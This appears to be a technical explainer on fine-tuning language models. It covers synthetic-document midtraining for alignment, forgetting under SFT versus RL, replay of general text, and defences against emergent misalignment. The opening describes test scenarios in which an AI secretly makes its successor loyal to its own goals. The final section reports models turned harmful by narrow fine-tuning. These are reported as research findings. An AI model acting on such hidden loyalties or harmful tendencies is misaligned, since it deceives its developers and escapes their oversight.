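To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI system's own goals. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned action when told in the prompt that they were AI assistants. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the first group of questions, but wrote none for the held-out group.

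| Training data | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop on held-out questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. The removal may have left the model with little information about what such situations involve.

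The difference persisted after fine-tuning. All the models received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. After this, with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with aligned documents. The documents about misaligned AI did no lasting harm, since after fine-tuning that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

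Adding the documents late worked almost as well. One version trained on 500M tokens of them, mixed with an equal amount of midtraining data, in a final stage that made up about 1% of its training. After fine-tuning, it was within about two percentage points of the version that had ten times as many of these tokens spread throughout its training.

After fine-tuning, the documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Some individual scores fell further, such as the score on easy science questions, which dropped from 85% to 74% when documents were added throughout training. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

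### What the multiple-choice test leaves open

A model that picked answers at random would make misaligned choices 50% of the time, so the 45% rate after ordinary pretraining may reflect weak preferences more than a consistent tendency to misbehave. The 9% rate does show a strong preference for the aligned answer. But choosing between two written actions is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task, and Tice and colleagues say their models were not capable enough for more realistic tests.

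The fine-tuning comparison is also weak because the training materials covered different risks. The synthetic documents dealt with deception, the pursuit of power and similar risks, whereas most of the safety examples in SFT and DPO dealt with users' requests for toxic or dangerous content. Fine-tuning therefore had little direct bearing on the behaviour in the test. The result shows that general safety training does not replace the documents, but it leaves open whether teaching the same lessons through SFT or DPO would have worked as well. The researchers also didn't test RL, which might change the model's choices further.

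In another experiment, the effect was much less persistent. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8B Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on a similar number of questions and answers. After unrelated instruction tuning on 2,500 examples, the models scored 48% and 42%, respectively. After 5,000 examples, both scored 52%.

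The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters. They added documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used about 5M tokens of documents instead of hundreds of millions, and trained only a small set of additional parameters. Their comparison is uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many training tokens as the answers. A developer can't assume that behaviour learned from documents will last, and has to measure it again after fine-tuning.

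### When to change the earlier data

Fine-tuning alone is usually enough when the base model already produces good responses fairly often and the task uses ordinary language. This is probably true of the tenant's summary, and the LIMA results give little reason to expect midtraining to help.

Changing the data used before fine-tuning makes more sense when the task's text looks very different from web text and the model rarely succeeds even with many attempts, as with code, mathematics and records of agents at work. It may also make sense when the fine-tuning dataset is too small to teach the missing skills. Comparing token frequencies is a quick first check of whether a proposed mixture is closer to the task than the original corpus, but it doesn't measure data quality.

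A developer who starts from an open base model can't introduce specialised data early in pretraining. In that case, the small-model results support mixing a moderate share of specialised data with plenty of general text, and the NVIDIA results support raising the learning rate only modestly. To check whether the new data helped, the developer can train a second copy of the base model on the same number of tokens of general text, give it and the midtrained model the same short fine-tuning run, and compare the two.

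For behaviour such as honesty, the simplest first step is to add relevant examples to the SFT and preference data, since no study covered here shows that pretraining documents work better than fine-tuning on the same subject. If the behaviour still fails to carry over to new situations, a developer who can repeat fine-tuning afterwards can add a late stage of training on synthetic documents, which takes fairly little compute. Either approach can be combined with mixing general text into fine-tuning, and some developers remove the boundaries between stages altogether.

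## Choosing between demonstrations and reinforcement learning

A developer with a suitable starting model can train it to imitate demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), or let it attempt the task and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning). The two methods often reach similar scores on the new task, but SFT usually causes the model to lose more of its earlier abilities.

### Why equally good models can forget different amounts

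Most requests have many good answers. The tenant might be equally happy with a full sentence about the boiler or a short note such as "Tues 9–5: no hot water, be home for engineer." Suppose the model already writes full sentences fairly often and almost never writes notes. Reinforcement learning that rewards both styles equally makes the full sentences more common. If the demonstrators all write notes, SFT has to change the model much more to make it equally useful.

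The parameters that produce summaries also produce translations and arithmetic, so a larger change is more likely to damage those abilities.

### A matched comparison

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B Qwen 2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. They also trained a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can. The Qwen model could already follow instructions, so it was not strictly a base model.

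SFT and RL used the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. RL rewarded only success, with no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. The two methods' learning-rate ranges overlapped, so a higher rate for SFT is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

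Six benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming measured forgetting in the language model. With RL, these scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops. In SFT on chemistry, 7B and 14B models scored higher overall but did not improve the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

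### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A developer can measure this during fine-tuning without listing every ability that the model might lose.

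Most of the evidence comes from a toy setting, a three-layer network that recognises clothing and labels handwritten digits. Any even label is correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so each image has five correct labels. The researchers fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence fit this forgetting with $R^2 = 0.96$, compared with 0.71 for the language models.

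Other measures did worse in the toy setting. The size of the change in parameters accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation, depending on how it was measured, and changes in internal activations accounted for just over half. The reverse KL divergence accounted for 93%, so these results give little reason to prefer one direction over the other.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.3. One way to make it always right is to remove the errors and keep A and B in their original proportion of six to one. A then has probability 0.857 and B has 0.143, and the divergence is

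$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{start}) = 0.857\ln\tfrac{0.857}{0.6}+0.143\ln\tfrac{0.143}{0.1} = \ln\tfrac{1}{0.7}\approx 0.36$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. If every demonstration gives answer B, the tuned model ends up giving only B, and the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{start}) = \ln\tfrac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30$$

Both models always answer correctly, but the second is more than six times as far from the original model. Removing the errors requires a shift of at least 0.36 nats. The second model's other 1.95 nats come from replacing the original model's mix of correct answers with B.

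This example uses the reverse direction, with the tuned model first, as in the RLHF penalty. The forgetting law in *RL's Razor* puts the starting model first. Both values would then be infinite, because the starting model sometimes makes errors that the tuned models never make. If both tuned models instead made errors 1% of the time, and the second still gave A 1% of the time, the values would be 0.78 and 3.25, so the second model's value would still be larger.

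On-policy training tends to produce the smaller change. A developer who samples answers from the starting model and keeps the correct ones gets about six As for every B, so training on them leaves the proportion roughly as it was. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of RL converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL divergence. Neural networks do not generally meet the conditions of the proof, and falling pass@k scores suggest that RL in practice loses some rare correct answers. But even a model that always answered A would have moved only 0.51 nats from the starting model by this measure.

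### SFT on the closest correct labels

If drift causes the forgetting, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its labels require little drift. In the toy setting, the researchers could calculate the correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions. For a picture of a 4, these labels spread the probability over the even digits in the proportions the network already gives them. One of the ordinary SFT datasets instead labelled every picture of an even digit as 0.

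SFT on the closest correct labels forgot less than RL at the same accuracy, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. Both results suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm. But nobody can calculate the closest correct labels for open-ended text, so the first test has no direct equivalent in language models.

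RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers by lowering their probability. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task with the 3B model to separate the effect of this difference from that of on-policy data.

| | The model's own responses | Responses from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect responses | GRPO | SimPO |

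"RL's Razor" compares four fine-tuning methods. GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE are on-policy, meaning they train on the current model's own responses, though 1–0 REINFORCE uses only the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO, train on a fixed set of responses. Models trained with the on-policy methods lost less of their earlier ability and drifted less from the original model. Including incorrect responses in training made little difference.

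This result counts against the rival explanation that RL forgets less because it learns from negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute that explanation to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Lai and colleagues trained a 7B vision-language model on seven tasks in succession. SFT lowered the model's score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while RL raised it to 54.2%. The learning rate was ten times higher for SFT, which may account for part of the gap.

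The June 2026 version of their paper explains the difference another way: in RL, the model learns mainly from problems it can already solve some of the time, whereas SFT pushes the model towards a demonstration however unlikely the model was to produce it. This is compatible with the KL account, since unlikely demonstrations require the most drift.

### Where the KL account is weaker

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, but its results fit the KL account less well. The study trained models of 1B to 8B parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a list of numbers. A 70B model generated the SFT demonstrations. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

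| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

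SFT produced larger gains than RL on instruction following and, for the Qwen model, a one-point larger gain on general knowledge, but it caused much more forgetting in every case. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a straight line. *RL's Razor* fitted a curve, so its 0.71 is not directly comparable. Chen, Razin and colleagues also pooled tasks whose typical divergences differ by a factor of twenty or more, and estimated each divergence from 100 examples, both of which could have weakened the correlation. But even within one task, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. When the 1B Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on the 70B model's responses gave a divergence of 48.4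 and a drop of 28.9 points. SFT on the 1B model's own correct responses, all sampled before training, gave a smaller divergence of 39.3 but a larger drop of 34.6 points.

The second result is also surprising because the trained model drifted a long way from the starting model. Correct responses sampled from the starting model keep their original proportions, so they are close to the ideal labels in the toy experiment. Training on labels close to the ideal therefore does not guarantee a small change. The model may have drifted because it trained repeatedly on a small fixed sample at a high learning rate. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

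*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3B model kept more of its abilities after RL than after SFT, despite a larger KL divergence. This is not a direct test of the law, because the RL run continued from the SFT model and the paper measured divergence on the old tasks' prompts.

In simulations by Chen, Razin and colleagues, whether SFT or RL forgot more depended on the shape of the model. They used bell curves, one standing for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, SFT forgot slightly less, as one might expect, because it minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for missing any part of the data. When the model had two curves, SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new target, while RL moved the second curve and left the first nearly intact. RL also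 began to forget when the target was far away.

### How often to refresh the data

Fully on-policy training needs new responses at every step, which takes a lot of compute. Chen, Razin and colleagues tried a version that uses less compute with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models. At the start of each epoch, the current model writes new responses, the developer keeps the correct ones, and SFT continues on those. This iterative SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on instruction following and general knowledge, with little or no forgetting. Sampling only once, before training, was not enough. The method still needs some form of reward to tell good responses from bad.

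### When RL also forgets

Later work on vision-language models found more forgetting with RL than earlier studies had. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. Its average across eleven other benchmark scores fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT. They argue that the earlier studies used older tasks, which the models may have seen in pretraining.

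They also point out that drift on the new task's prompts says little about the old tasks unless the two are similar. If $B$ is the range of the old task's reward and $H$ the maximum response length, the change in average reward on the old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)}$$

where $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts, with text written by the old model. For responses of up to 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, a score can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The same divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee.

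Average scores can also hide losses on individual benchmarks. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models of 2B to 8B parameters with RL on one subject at a time. Some benchmark scores lost as much as 67% of their original value, but the average stayed flat because others rose. Four text-only models showed little forgetting.

### Limiting drift when there are only demonstrations

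Without a reward, a developer can still limit how fast SFT changes the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow the clipping rule from PPO. For each demonstrated token $y_t$, they compare its current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

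Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_t,\;\text{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

For each token, this is the smaller of $r_t$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that starts at probability 0.10 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.128. After a few steps the developer replaces the old copy with the current model, and the limit rises to about 0.164. Reaching 0.9 takes at least nine such rounds if the probability never overshoots the limit, though it sometimes does because updates for other tokens also affect it.

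Zhu and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models on long worked solutions in mathematics.

| Model | Measure | Before training | SFT | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 73.9 | 54.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 78.1 | 33.5 | 69.8 |

Models trained with Proximal SFT learned almost as much mathematics and kept most of their ability to follow instructions. On the six other general benchmarks, Proximal SFT outscored SFT by an average of about 4 points for Llama but less than 1 for Qwen. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT did not preserve instruction following.

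Proximal SFT limits how fast the model drifts but not how far in total, because the old copy keeps being updated. When the researchers froze the copy, the Qwen model learned very little. Starting with ordinary SFT improved the mathematics scores but lost the benefit for instruction following. Proximal SFT can also take longer. The selected Qwen checkpoint came after 1,300 steps, compared with 700 for SFT.

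Demonstrations can also guide on-policy training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a request and a demonstration, while the student's contains only the request. The student writes a response, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. For the tenant's letter, the teacher's prompt would include a good summary and an instruction to write its own.

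In self-distillation, a model that has been shown a demonstration acts as the teacher for the same model without one. On a tool-use task, a 7B model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when shown a demonstration. This teacher was 0.68 nats from the starting model, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was 1.26 nats away. On science questions, self-distillation beat SFT by 4 points at 7B and 7 points at 14B, but did worse at 3B, because small models learn less from an example in the prompt. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the compute of SFT and struggles with large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it normally does not.

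### The choice in practice

RL is the better first choice when the developer has a reward that reliably identifies good responses and the model already succeeds some of the time. Mathematics with checkable answers often meets both conditions. Two studies, one by Chen, Razin and colleagues and the other by Shenfeld and colleagues, found that RL can keep forgetting low without a KL penalty, though the penalty may still help protect against errors in the reward.

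The tenant's summary probably meets the second condition but not the first, so RL would need a reward model and the preference data to train it. For a single narrow task, a few hundred good demonstrations may take less work. If demonstrations are used, self-distillation is worth trying when the model writes good summaries after being shown an example. Proximal SFT is a simpler alternative that does not require sampling.

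Demonstrations remain necessary when the model almost never succeeds. They are also the most direct way to teach an unfamiliar format or a method that the model does not use. Some drift is unavoidable in these cases, but the amount depends partly on the source of the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from a 32B Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a 12B Gemma model than in a 14B Qwen model, whose own responses were probably more similar to the demonstrations. If several sources are equally accurate, a developer can choose the one whose responses are most probable under the starting model.

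Many developers use demonstrations first and RL afterwards. *TSRL* (2026) describes a more selective method for agents, which uses demonstrations only in situations that the agent finds hard. If SFT comes first, the damage it causes may remain after RL. Zhu and colleagues' 8B Llama model scored 31.9% on instruction following after ordinary SFT and then RL on mathematics, but 71.0% when Proximal SFT replaced ordinary SFT.

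## Mixing general text into supervised fine-tuning

Developers can limit forgetting in SFT with replay, which means mixing in data like that used in an earlier training stage. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model to summarise letters might make every tenth training example a web page or an unrelated request. Developers have mostly used replay to protect old abilities, but it can also improve the ability being trained.

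### The auxiliary loss of GPT-1

The practice of keeping a language-modelling term in fine-tuning is as old as the GPT models. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) introduced GPT-1, which has about 117M parameters, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on books and then fine-tuned it separately on each of a set of tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. For a labelled dataset $C$, fine-tuning maximised

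$$L_3(C) = L_2(C) + \lambda\,L_1(C)$$

Here $L_2$ is the log-probability of the correct labels, $L_1$ is the log-probability of the tokens in the input texts, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The $L_1$ term continued to train the model to predict text, but it used the new task's text instead of the books, so this is not quite replay.

The extra term made little difference to the average score across eight tasks, which was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it. It raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.1% on a task that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, and lowered the score on judging grammar from 47.9 to 45.4. Radford and colleagues concluded that only larger datasets benefit, although one of the smallest, with 2,490 examples, gained 1.6 points. They measured only the new tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the term reduced forgetting.

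### The modern procedure

Today's version draws the extra text from outside the new dataset. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training data is general text, the model minimises, on average,

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the next-token loss on the general text.

Few companies publish their pretraining corpora, so the developer first chooses substitutes for the earlier data, such as an open web corpus for pretraining text and an open instruction dataset for an earlier round of fine-tuning. The developer then trains with several values of $\rho$, including zero, and tunes the learning rate. Each run tracks the loss on held-out examples of the new task and on held-out general text. If the loss on general text rises, a larger $\rho$ or a lower learning rate may help. If the loss on the new task ends up higher than without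 replay, $\rho$ is probably too large.

Replay takes extra compute. To see the same number of target examples, the model needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many training steps. A run of 1,000 steps grows to 1,010 at $\rho = 0.01$, 2,000 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 4,000 at $\rho = 0.75$. Fine-tuning is usually short enough that the extra steps are practical.

### Replay can improve the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing general text into fine-tuning often helps with the new task. They trained 150M-parameter models on about 4B tokens in total, all from the web corpus C4 except for 4M from a target dataset of mathematics, code or instructions with responses. In the ordinary fine-tuning runs, they trained on all the web text first and the target data afterwards. In the replay runs, they moved some of the web text into the second stage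 and shortened the first by the same amount, so the gains did not come from extra compute.

To make the comparison fair, Kotha and Liang tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data for ordinary fine-tuning. They measured the benefit of replay as data efficiency, or how many times more target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to match the result with replay. To estimate this, they trained reference models on 4M to 64M target tokens, fitted a curve from the amount of data to the loss, and used it to convert each loss to an equivalent amount of data.

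The best replay fraction improved data efficiency by 1.87 times for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions would therefore have needed about 7.5M tokens to match what replay achieved with 4M. (The paper's main text reports the 1.87 for instructions, but a figure caption reports it for mathematics.) Code tolerated less replay than the other two, perhaps because C4 excludes code and so has little in common with it.

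These improvements were measured in loss because models this small score no better than chance on most benchmarks. Kotha and Liang therefore also tested 8B Llama 3.1 models on two tasks that are probably rare in pretraining. For one, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on demonstrations of people using websites, and replayed open instruction data. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and replay improved it by up to 4.5%. Replaying general instruction data worked better than replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. The scoring compared the model's actions with recorded ones offline, so it doesn't measure how often the model would complete a task on a live website. The runs also used the settings of an earlier study, so the best possible accuracy without replay may be somewhat higher.

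The other task was Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, the main public collection of web pages. Kotha and Liang continued training the 8B base model on 200M tokens of Basque, with open web text as replay data. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%. It also helped in a smaller run with 40M tokens of Basque, and a wide range of replay fractions worked.

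### Why general text might help

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations but consider neither settled. The first is that training is unstable early in fine-tuning, when the loss jumps and takes a while to recover. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt, and the longer run leaves more time for the loss to recover.

The other is overfitting. With few target examples, a model fits their accidental details as well as what they have in common. Suppose a model has to estimate a number that is 0.5 for the target task and 0 for general text, and each example gives that number plus noise of variance 1. The average of four target examples has an expected squared error of 0.25. Adding four general examples pulls the average halfway to zero, which adds $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$ to the error, but it also halves the noise variance to 0.125, so the total falls to 0.19. With 100 target examples, the error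 is only 0.01, and adding 100 general ones raises it to 0.07. Replay therefore helps when target data are scarce and noisy, but only if the general data are close enough to the target.

Kotha and Liang found the same pattern in a linear regression with 400 parameters, where penalizing distance from the pretrained solution worked even better than replay. They expected weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training, to have a similar effect in language models, but it helped little, gaining less than 2% on the web-navigation task. This may be because weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, whereas the regression penalty pulls them towards their pretrained values.

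### When the model has already seen the target data

Replay helps much less if pretraining already contained target data. Kotha and Liang tested this with a single continuous learning-rate schedule instead of a fresh one for fine-tuning. When all the target data came at the end of training, replay improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.53 for code, 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instructions. But when they moved 75% of the code data into the first stage of training, replay no longer helped. The trend was similar for mathematics and instructions.

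Moving some of the target data earlier can also work better than replay alone. The best schedules that combined the two improved data efficiency by 2.49 times for mathematics and 4.80 times for instructions. For code, the best schedule left all the target data at the end and only added replay. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports a similar advantage for early exposure in 1B models trained on 200B tokens. Mixing 300M tokens of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs into pretraining, and then fine-tuning on the same data, gave a lower loss on each subject than fine-tuning alone. Adding replay to the fine-tuning did not eliminate this difference.

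Instructions gained the most from replay even though they are closer to C4 than code is, so replay doesn't necessarily work best on the data least like web text. The experiment on early exposure varied whether a model had already seen the target dataset, while the comparison between subjects varied how much general text resembles that dataset. A developer can expect the largest gains when the target examples are few and new to the model but have something in common with the replay text.

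The single learning-rate schedule alone improved data efficiency more than replay did, by 2.77 times for instructions and 9.92 times for code, probably because fine-tuning no longer began from a model whose learning rate had fallen to zero. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to publish checkpoints from before the learning rate falls.

### How much replay prevents forgetting

A developer who only wants to limit forgetting may need very little general text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 41M to 1.27B parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of each kind from 300,000 to 30M tokens and the share of pretraining text in the training mix from zero to 5%. They stopped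 each run where the loss on held-out target text was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text.

The pretraining loss after fine-tuning closely followed

$$L_{\text{gen}} = L_{\text{gen}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+B\rho)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_{\text{gen}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $N$ the number of parameters. The other letters are positive constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, because training runs for longer before it starts to overfit, and shrinks with the size of the model. Replay acts as if it multiplied the model's size by $1+B\rho$.

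The constant $B$ varies widely between fine-tuning datasets. For mathematics problems, which look very different from web text, $B$ is 9,135 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so 1% replay divides the middle term by 28. For a 41M model fine-tuned on 30M tokens of mathematics, the fitted law predicts that the pretraining loss rises by 1.82 nats with no replay and by 0.12 nats with 1% replay. For Wikipedia, $B$ is 287 and $\alpha$ is 0.53, so 1% replay halves the term. Wikipedia is close to the pretraining data, so there is less forgetting to prevent.

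About half of the remaining 0.12 nats is the constant $E$, which replay cannot remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and raising it again undoes some of the benefit, even if the model trains only on pretraining text.

The law predicts the pretraining loss with an average error of about 0.5%. At a loss of 3, that is 0.015 nats, which is small compared with the worst forgetting but not the mildest. Constants fitted on models of up to 334M parameters and datasets of up to 3M tokens also predicted the results for larger models and datasets to within about 0.8%, so a developer can estimate forgetting from small runs.

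These findings support a rule of thumb of 1% replay, which adds about 1% to the number of steps. The replay text has to be varied, because the model can also overfit to a small sample repeated many times. In one run, 1% amounted to about 600,000 tokens. The rule comes from fine-tuning on plain text with real pretraining data for replay, and loss on web text may not show whether the model has lost a particular ability. The 1% rule also has a different purpose from the much larger fractions that Kotha and Liang used. In the experiments by Bethune and colleagues, replay of up to 5% had little effect on the target loss, apart from slight improvements in some cases where target data were scarce.

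### Choosing the stand-in

When the original pretraining data are unavailable, the model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a 205M model on 30B tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10M tokens of mathematical text. Replaying text sampled from the model before fine-tuning removed most of the forgetting and worked about as well as replaying real pretraining text.

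Sampling from an instruction-tuned model is harder, because its input normally includes a user's request. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the special token that marks the start of a text. The resulting samples resembled pretraining data and included a medical abstract, a retelling of Cinderella and a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and compared these samples with Olmo 3's open pretraining data.

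The best stand-in depended on the loss. With the usual next-token loss, replaying the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was learning a second new distribution on top of Verilog. A KL penalty on the replay text nearly eliminated forgetting with either kind of data:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{replay}}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

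Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Suppose a replayed letter begins "Dear resident", and $\pi_0$ gave "resident" a probability of 0.1. The next-token loss pushes this probability up, even though 0.1 was reasonable. The KL penalty is zero as long as the model's predictions match those of $\pi_0$, whichever word comes next in the letter. If the replay text was sampled from $\pi_0$, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but the next-token gradient is noisier because it uses one sampled token instead of the whole distribution.

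Developers who further train a fine-tuned model often also have access to some of its original fine-tuning data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers published its fine-tuning data. The training mixture combined some of that data with long worked solutions and new responses from the unmodified model.

Replay also reduces the forgetting that a high learning rate causes. When Marek and colleagues trained 6M-parameter models on English and then Spanish, a low rate limited forgetting, as in earlier studies, but needed proportionally more steps. With replay, they could use a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, with little forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for larger models. Raising the learning rate again and replaying a small share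 of the old data let models of 405M and 10B parameters learn new corpora with almost no decline in performance on the original one.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. For example, the checkpoints trained on insecure code became more likely to choose harmful answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several have tested whether mixing in ordinary data prevents it.

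Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 7B and 32B parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. In some runs, they added ordinary requests and responses equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. They also measured how often the models gave harmful answers on the fine-tuning subject. This rate shows whether a defence stops the model from learning from its fine-tuning data, although such answers would be undesirable in a real product. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7B model, from one run each.

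| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the fine-tuning subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Random ordinary data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary requests, original model's responses | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| KL penalty on the fine-tuning data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |

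Mixing in even randomly chosen ordinary data removed most of the harmful answers to general questions without weakening what the model learned from the narrow task. To select better examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared the original model's loss on each example with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models. They kept the examples where the misaligned models' loss was highest relative to the original's, and left out refusals, which had made the tuned models less coherent.

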